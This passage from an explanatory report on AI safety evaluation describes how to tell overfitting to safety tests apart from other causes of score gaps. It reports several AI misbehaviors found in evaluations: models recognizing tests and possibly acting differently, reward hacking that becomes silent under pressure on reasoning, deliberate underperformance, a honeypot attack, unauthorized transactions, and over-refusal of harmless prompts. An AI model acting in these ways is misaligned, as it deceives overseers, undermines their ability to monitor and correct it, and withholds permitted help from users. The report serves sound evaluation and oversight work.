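Models that gave a higher probability to the GSM8k questions tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests some had partly memorized them. But one of the most overfitted models gave them a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar questions or chosen the final version by its benchmark score. Overfitting explained only part of the models' scores. Phi‑2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

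### Retests of safety behavior

Recent safety retests show larger drops and weaker agreement between rankings, but they also differ from the original tests in ways other than using new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety filters, which are models that detect harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on 1,300 public prompts (91.0%) but scored 33.8% on 145 new ones. The paper describes this as consistent with severe overfitting. But the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm in context, so difficulty could account for much of the 57-point drop.

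*SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' scores on existing refusal tests with their scores on newly generated safety prompts. The average score across the existing tests had a correlation of 0.73 with the new results. Correlations for individual tests ranged from about zero to 0.68, so a developer that relies on one old test may misjudge which models are safest on new prompts.

Even the 0.73 may partly reflect how readily models refuse any prompt. Models that did better on the new harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A developer could see good results on new harmful prompts for several versions simply because each version refuses more of everything, so it should also track refusals of harmless prompts.

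These studies compare different models at one time, so they can't show whether one developer's gap has grown.

### Tracking the gap across versions

To find out, a developer can prepare for repeated testing when it first builds the gate:

1. **Split the original prompts at random.** One part becomes the gate set and the other stays unused, as on Kaggle. Staff who train or choose models should not see the unused part.
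2. **Write a new sample for each release.** Authors follow the original recipe and do not see the new version's failures. The developer also opens a portion of the unused prompts, which match the gate set's difficulty better but may become dated.
3. **Rerun old versions.** Every version answers the gate set and the new sample under the same settings, and one grader labels all the replies. The developer has to keep the old models to do this.
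4. **Plot the corrected gap.** The developer subtracts the gap for a version from before the gate, as explained earlier, and shows the margin of error.
5. **Retire opened prompts.** Once staff have read the failures or used the scores to choose a version, the sample is no longer fresh.

The invented results below are for a gate set of 2,000 prompts and a new sample of the same size. Version 0 predates the gate.

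| Version | Gate failures (G) | Fresh failures (F) | F − G | Corrected gap (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 13% | 1 point | |
| 1 | 8% | 9.5% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points (±2.7) |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 3 points | 2 points (±2.6) |
| 3 | 2% | 7.5% | 5.5 points | 4.5 points (±2.4) |

From version 0 to version 3, the failure rate fell by 10 points on the gate set and 5.5 points on fresh prompts. The corrected gap is the difference, 4.5 points. More than half of the apparent progress was real, but most of that real progress came before version 3. From version 2 to version 3, the failure rate fell by 3 points on the gate set and only half a point on fresh prompts.

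The gap grew by 4 points between versions 1 and 3, with a margin of about 2.2 points. This margin is smaller than those in the table because version 0's results cancel out. A corrected gap that stayed near 2 points for every version would look more like repeated selection among candidates than accumulated overfitting.

As in the earlier worked example, the corrected gap depends on the scale. On the probit scale, prompts that raise a 12% failure rate to 13% would raise a 2% rate to about 2.2%, rather than 3%. Version 3's corrected gap would then be about 5.3 points instead of 4.5. The developer should use one scale for the whole series.

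Keeping the retired samples and running every version on all of them is also useful. If a version does much better on samples that staff had read before training it than on later ones, and older versions show no such difference, staff have probably fitted the model to the samples they read.

The developer should test the models without outside filters, or with the same filters each time. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A series that mixed filtered and unfiltered results would show an improvement even if the models had not changed.

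### Saturated and replaced tests

A test can no longer measure progress between versions once they reach the top score. On OpenAI's test of known prompt injection attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, the pass rate rose over successive versions from 64.9% for GPT‑5.1 Thinking to 97.1%, 99.8% and then 100% for GPT‑5.5. It was still 100% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's July card. Yet Sol failed 3.77% of the time against GPT‑Red's attacks through outside material. GPT‑Red may simply be a stronger attacker, so this doesn't prove overfitting.

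A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated ChatGPT models, gave scores for several successive versions on the same tests. The table shows some of the pass rates.

| Test | GPT‑5.3 Instant | GPT‑5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT‑5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
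| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Self-harm, with simulated users | 81.6% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The hate and extremism tests may be very small. OpenAI doesn't give their sizes, but the hate scores are consistent with 57 prompts and the extremism scores with 53. At those sizes, the drop in the extremism score from the June update to Sol amounts to two prompts, and a perfect score on the hate test shows only that the failure rate on such prompts is probably below about 5%.

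For sexual content, the failure rate fell from 16.4% to 1.1% with the May update, then rose to 8.6% with Sol. The May update may have been much better in general and Sol worse, or training for the May update may have mainly fixed cases like those in the test, and the fix may have only partly carried over to Sol. Testing on new prompts could help show which is right. On self-harm, OpenAI saw no increase in poor responses during online experiments, despite Sol's lower test score.

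Replacing a saturated test with a harder one makes it possible to detect differences between models again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. When OpenAI replaced its Standard evaluations with the harder Production Benchmarks, a model's score could fall even if its behavior had not changed. In July 2026, OpenAI also merged its hate and harassment tests, so the separate scores in earlier cards could not be continued directly. Renaming the "violence" test "gore" did not cause this problem, because the test itself stayed the same. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and data change.

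OpenAI reduces this problem by including recent models in each new table, though it uses their latest versions, which are not always the ones it first released. To connect an old test to its replacement, a developer would need to run several unchanged model versions on both before retiring the old one. It should also check that the replacement predicts results on other held-out tests. OpenAI did this check informally for HealthBench, its test of health advice, which it believes is nearing the point where noise hides further progress. It found that gains on a newer version, HealthBench Professional, predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on the original did.

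No developer appears to have published behavioral results for every version in a series, both at the gate and on new samples. OpenAI's August card gives gate results for several versions, but not their results on prompts that staff had never used.

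## How can overfitting be told apart from other causes of a gap?

Overfitting makes a model do better on the gate prompts than on equivalent prompts that could not have influenced its training or selection. The cleanest way to detect it is to split the prompts at random, as described earlier, and hide half from the staff who train and choose models. Grader mistakes, unusual difficulty and a recognizable test format affect both halves equally, so a difference between the halves comes from overfitting or chance. A developer has to examine the other possible causes one at a time if it has no hidden half, or if results on the two halves match but the model behaves differently in real use.

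### Selection on past failures

Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts 30% of the time. Staff run every prompt once and keep the 300 or so that the model failed. If they run the same model on those 300 again, it will fail only about 90. The measured failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, although nobody has changed the model.

Some prompts are harder than others. Suppose a model fails each of 800 easy prompts 5% of the time and each of 200 hard prompts 80% of the time. One run produces about 200 failures, 40 of them on easy prompts. If staff rerun those 200 prompts on the unchanged model, it fails about 130 of them, or 65%, which looks like an improvement. If staff keep only prompts that the model failed three times in a row, almost all of them will be hard, and the unchanged model will fail about 80% of them on the next run. Requiring repeated failures therefore reduces the false improvement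 but doesn't eliminate it.

The developer can remove this error by discarding the runs it used to choose the prompts and testing the old model again. OpenAI's tables appear to avoid the error in its crudest form. In the GPT‑5.5 card, GPT‑5.1 Thinking passes at least 70% of the Production Benchmarks prompts in every category, so those scores can't be a record of its own selected failures.

A gate set made from the old model's failures favors a new model with different weaknesses, even if the old model is rerun. Suppose each model reliably fails 100 of 1,000 prompts, but only 40 of those prompts are the same. On a gate set of the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails 100% and the new one 40%, even though they are equally safe.

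The developer can check for this by building another set from the new model's failures on the same 1,000 prompts. In this example, each model fails 40% of the set built from the other's failures, so neither model is better. If the new model instead failed only 60 prompts, including the same 40, it would still fail 40% of the old model's set, but the old model would fail 67% of the new model's set. Dividing 40% by 67% gives 0.6, the true ratio of the new model's failure rate to the old model's (60 to 100), because the 40 shared failures cancel out.

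### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual because someone is checking, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. Either way, the test results misrepresent how the model behaves in use, even without overfitting.

To find out how recognizable tests are, Williams and colleagues had separate runs of GPT‑5.2 judge whether complete transcripts of the model's work came from ordinary use or an evaluation. These runs labeled as evaluations 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each of six groups of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. Their reasoning mostly pointed to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the mislabeled real conversations were from users informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

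Fresh prompts written to the same recipe usually have the same format, so F stays close to G even if both differ from the rate in real conversations. A developer who looked only at F − G would correctly find no overfitting to particular prompts but could still misjudge how the model behaves in use.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice it unprompted. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT‑5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. They found none in 8 of 15 tests for scheming (covertly working against what its developer or user wants), although the detector had identified nearly every transcript as a test. Such statements appeared in 26.8% of runs across all 15 tests, but one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and nearly all the statements.

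Noticing a test doesn't prove that a model changed its behavior. Williams and colleagues again used a separate run of GPT‑5.2 as a monitor, this time to rate from 0 to 100 how much the model's reasoning about grading or monitoring affected its decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in tests that offered a chance to cheat the grading, and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings are suggestive, but they are based only on the monitor's interpretation of the written reasoning and don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't noticed the test.

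Examples conflict on whether models behave better when they recognize monitoring or a test. In one example on OpenAI's alignment research site, a model told not to write code considers doing so anyway, reasons that reviewers will see it, and decides to obey. Awareness of monitoring plausibly changed the outcome here. In OpenAI's honeypot test, however, GPT‑5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of all runs, though it sometimes reasoned about how the honeypot worked as a test.

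Replays can also contain clues that they are tests. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of GPT‑6 Astra's transcripts and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so part of the difference may come from Astra's greater tendency to mention tests rather than from a flaw in the replay. In a comparison OpenAI considers more informative, a judge model was given a real and a replayed transcript of the same task and chose Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

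Astra voiced awareness much more often in Apollo Research's invented scenarios. At a high reasoning setting, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT‑5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, it was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in these scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

To test whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, a developer can present the same requests in a format with the usual signs of a test and in one that resembles ordinary use. The developer should first confirm that a detector can't easily recognize the second format as a test. Suppose the model fails 2% of 500 requests in the test format and 8% in the realistic format. The requests and the grader are the same, so the 6-point difference comes from the format, and awareness is the most likely reason.

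OpenAI's check for Astra kept only the tasks where neither model had mentioned an evaluation. This is weaker evidence, because a model can recognize a test without writing about it. The tasks that prompt such remarks may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Grader error and drift

A grader's mistakes can create a gap even if its error rate stays constant. Suppose an update halves a model's failures, from 20% to 10% on the gate and from 20 to 10 per 100,000 in production. The grader also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 acceptable replies. These false flags barely change the gate result, but they add about 10 per 100,000 to the production rate, so the measured rate falls only from 30 to 20. The carried-over share is then about 0.58 instead of 1, although the improvement carried over completely.

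The risk of grader error is greatest when a behavior is rare. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes running automatic graders on the model's responses to 50,000 random user prompts, and says that many of the flagged cases were probably false positives. The usual check is to have people label a random sample of flagged replies from each version, along with some unflagged ones. If 40% of the old version's flags are correct but only 20% of the new version's are, then with equal numbers of flags, the new version has half as many real cases among them.

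Each grading mistake changes the score more when the test set is small. GPT‑5.5's low hate score came from translation requests that broke no policy. Its score and GPT‑5.4's are both consistent with a test of 53 prompts, on which GPT‑5.5 would have failed 7 and GPT‑5.4 would have failed 3. If the test was that size, four acceptable translations marked as failures could account for the whole decline.

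Scores can also shift because the developer changes the grader, the prompts or the version of an older model that it uses for comparison. Williams and colleagues took their challenging-prompt scores from OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT‑5.4, in which GPT‑5.1 Thinking failed 16.3% of prompts on non-violent wrongdoing. In the April card for GPT‑5.5, the same model failed 1.0%. OpenAI did not explain the change, which could come from a new grader, a new dataset or a later version of GPT‑5.1.

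The same kind of drift affects the hate category, which has one of the clearest gaps between the challenging prompts and real use. In the April figures, the failure rate fell from 19.2% for GPT‑5.1 to 7.3% for GPT‑5.2, a much smaller improvement than in the March figures. Using the April figures with the same production rates raises the carried-over share from 0.37 to 0.78. Much of the apparent gap may therefore have come from measurement rather than the model.

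To isolate drift, a developer can label the old model's saved replies with both the old grader and the new one. Any difference in the labels must come from the graders. The developer can then run the same saved model on the same prompts again and label both sets of replies with one grader. A difference beyond normal variation points to a change in the model's settings or the surrounding software.

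A model can also become fitted to what a grader rewards instead of to particular prompts. HealthBench, a test of health advice, can give higher scores to longer answers, so OpenAI now adjusts for length. The adjustment lowered GPT‑5.1's score from 64.2 to 50.9 and GPT‑5's from 63.1 to 57.7. GPT‑5.1 lost more points because its answers were about 45% longer. A model could therefore gain points without giving better advice, though these scores don't show that OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1 to exploit the test. Fresh prompts with the same grader would not reveal the problem, so a developer needs a different grader or human experts.

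### Changes in what people ask

Production rates can change because users send different requests. Williams and colleagues found that rates under a single model varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between models. But OpenAI also changed the system prompt during those weeks, so the variation may not come only from differences in users' requests.

Replaying the same model on conversations from two periods gives a better estimate of how much the conversations affect the rates. The published rates allow this comparison for GPT‑5.2, which answered conversations from GPT‑5.1's period and from its own. Across nine kinds of disallowed content, its rates on the two sets differed by a median factor of 1.7, while production rates changed by a median factor of 1.3 when OpenAI moved from GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.2. The pattern was reversed for GPT‑5.1, whose rates on the two sets differed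 by a median factor of 1.2, while production rates changed by a median factor of 1.8 when OpenAI moved to it from GPT‑5. Some of these rates are based on only a few replies, so chance inflates all four figures.

A developer can test whether the requests or the model caused the gap by having both the old and new models answer conversations from before and after the release. If both models do worse on the later conversations, the requests have probably become riskier. If the new model does worse than the old one on both sets, the model is the more likely cause.

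The later conversations in this comparison also contain the new model's own earlier replies. If those replies gradually encouraged users to make worse requests, the developer could wrongly attribute the gap to a change in use. The developer can check for this by repeating the comparison with only the opening message of each conversation, which no reply in that conversation could have influenced.

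### System prompts and filters

Developers often test a model without the safeguards that surround it in the product. OpenAI's deception tests for Astra, for example, left out standard instructions that all of OpenAI's own products include to discourage deception. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy to the system prompt and filters users' requests when it offers the model to outside developers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that an input filter blocks almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. If an update made the model itself better at refusing those requests, users would see almost no difference.

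OpenAI's workplace tests of Astra show how much safeguards can change a comparison between models. Without instructions on when to ask for approval, Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%, a 5.6-fold difference. With the instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%, a 1.7-fold difference. If a release test omitted the instructions and the product included them, the carried-over share would be about 0.3. The instructions alone could explain that result, without any overfitting to particular prompts.

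A filter that catches the same proportion of both models' failures lowers the production rates without changing their ratio. A filter creates a gap in the amount of improvement only if it catches some kinds of failure better than others. Suppose an update cuts blatant failures from 100 to 10 per 100,000 replies but leaves 20 subtle ones unchanged. The model's total falls from 120 to 30, a fourfold improvement. If the filter catches 95% of blatant failures and none of the subtle ones, the rate users experience falls only from 25 to 20.5.

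Evaluators can check whether production safeguards explain the gap by running both versions of the model on the same prompts, with and without the safeguards. If the improvement is large without them and small with them, the safeguards explain at least part of the gap. The safer version may still be worth releasing, because the safeguards can fail and some customers may use the model without them.

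### Displacement

Training can also suppress the form of a behavior that the grader counts while the behavior continues in another form. This happened with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) in a Google training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused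 the decline in mentions.

If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model may also have written less about the hacks it still mentioned, which would help explain the much larger fall in terminology. A release test based on that terminology would have shown a large improvement while hacking became more common, and repeating the test on new prompts with the same grading would have produced the same error.

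A developer can detect this kind of displacement by grading the model's actions separately from its reasoning. If the reasoning draws fewer flags but the actions draw as many as before, the model has probably become less open rather than better behaved. Grading actions alone is not always enough, because deliberate underperformance can look just like an honest mistake, as OpenAI points out.

Models can also become less open without training like that in Google's run. OpenAI found that Astra was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that this ability grew during reinforcement learning. Yet OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training.

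A fix may also suppress one behavior and leave related ones in place. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, thought Astra's near-zero scores on specific misbehaviors suggested "whack-a-mole / papering over specific problems". If Greenblatt is right, tests of related behaviors that OpenAI did not target should show much less improvement. Astra's results on such tests are mixed.

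The developer can prepare for this by listing related behaviors before training and measuring all of them afterward. It should also look for increases within broad categories. For GPT‑5.5, OpenAI sorted flagged coding transcripts by the user's situation and the model's harmful action, and found significant increases in some specific failures, such as treating existing work as the model's own or acting when the user had only asked a question.

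A grader may undercount a failure that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this by removing each category of misbehavior from its monitor's instructions, one at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of serious cases as at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious, and people mainly review transcripts with that rating. If training replaced a kind of serious misbehavior that the instructions describe with one they don't, the count of serious cases could fall by more than half even if the model behaved no better.

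### Matching results to causes

The table shows how each cause typically changes failure rates when a new version replaces an old one. It applies when staff chose the fresh prompts for difficulty in the same way as the gate prompts. Several causes can operate at once, so the pattern only suggests which check to run first.

| Gate set | Fresh prompts | Replays | Real use | Likeliest cause | Check |
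|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Small fall | Small fall | Small fall | Overfitting | Compare randomly split prompts that staff did and did not see |
| Large fall from the recorded failures, small fall from a rerun | Small fall | Small fall | Small fall | Selection on past failures | Rerun the old model; build a matching set from the new model's failures |
| Large fall | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Evaluation awareness, or a fix that helps only with hard cases | Give the same requests in test-like and realistic formats |
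| Fall | Fall | Fall on old conversations | Rise or little change | Changing use | Replay both models on old and new conversations |
| Fall | Fall | Fall without safeguards | Low before and after | Production safeguards | Run both models with and without safeguards |
| Sudden change, even for old versions | Same change | Same change | Same change | Grader drift | Label saved replies with both graders |
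| Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall in the target behavior, rise in related ones | Displacement | Grade actions separately; measure related behaviors |
| Fall | Similar fall | Similar fall | Similar fall | Real improvement | Have people or a different grader label a sample |
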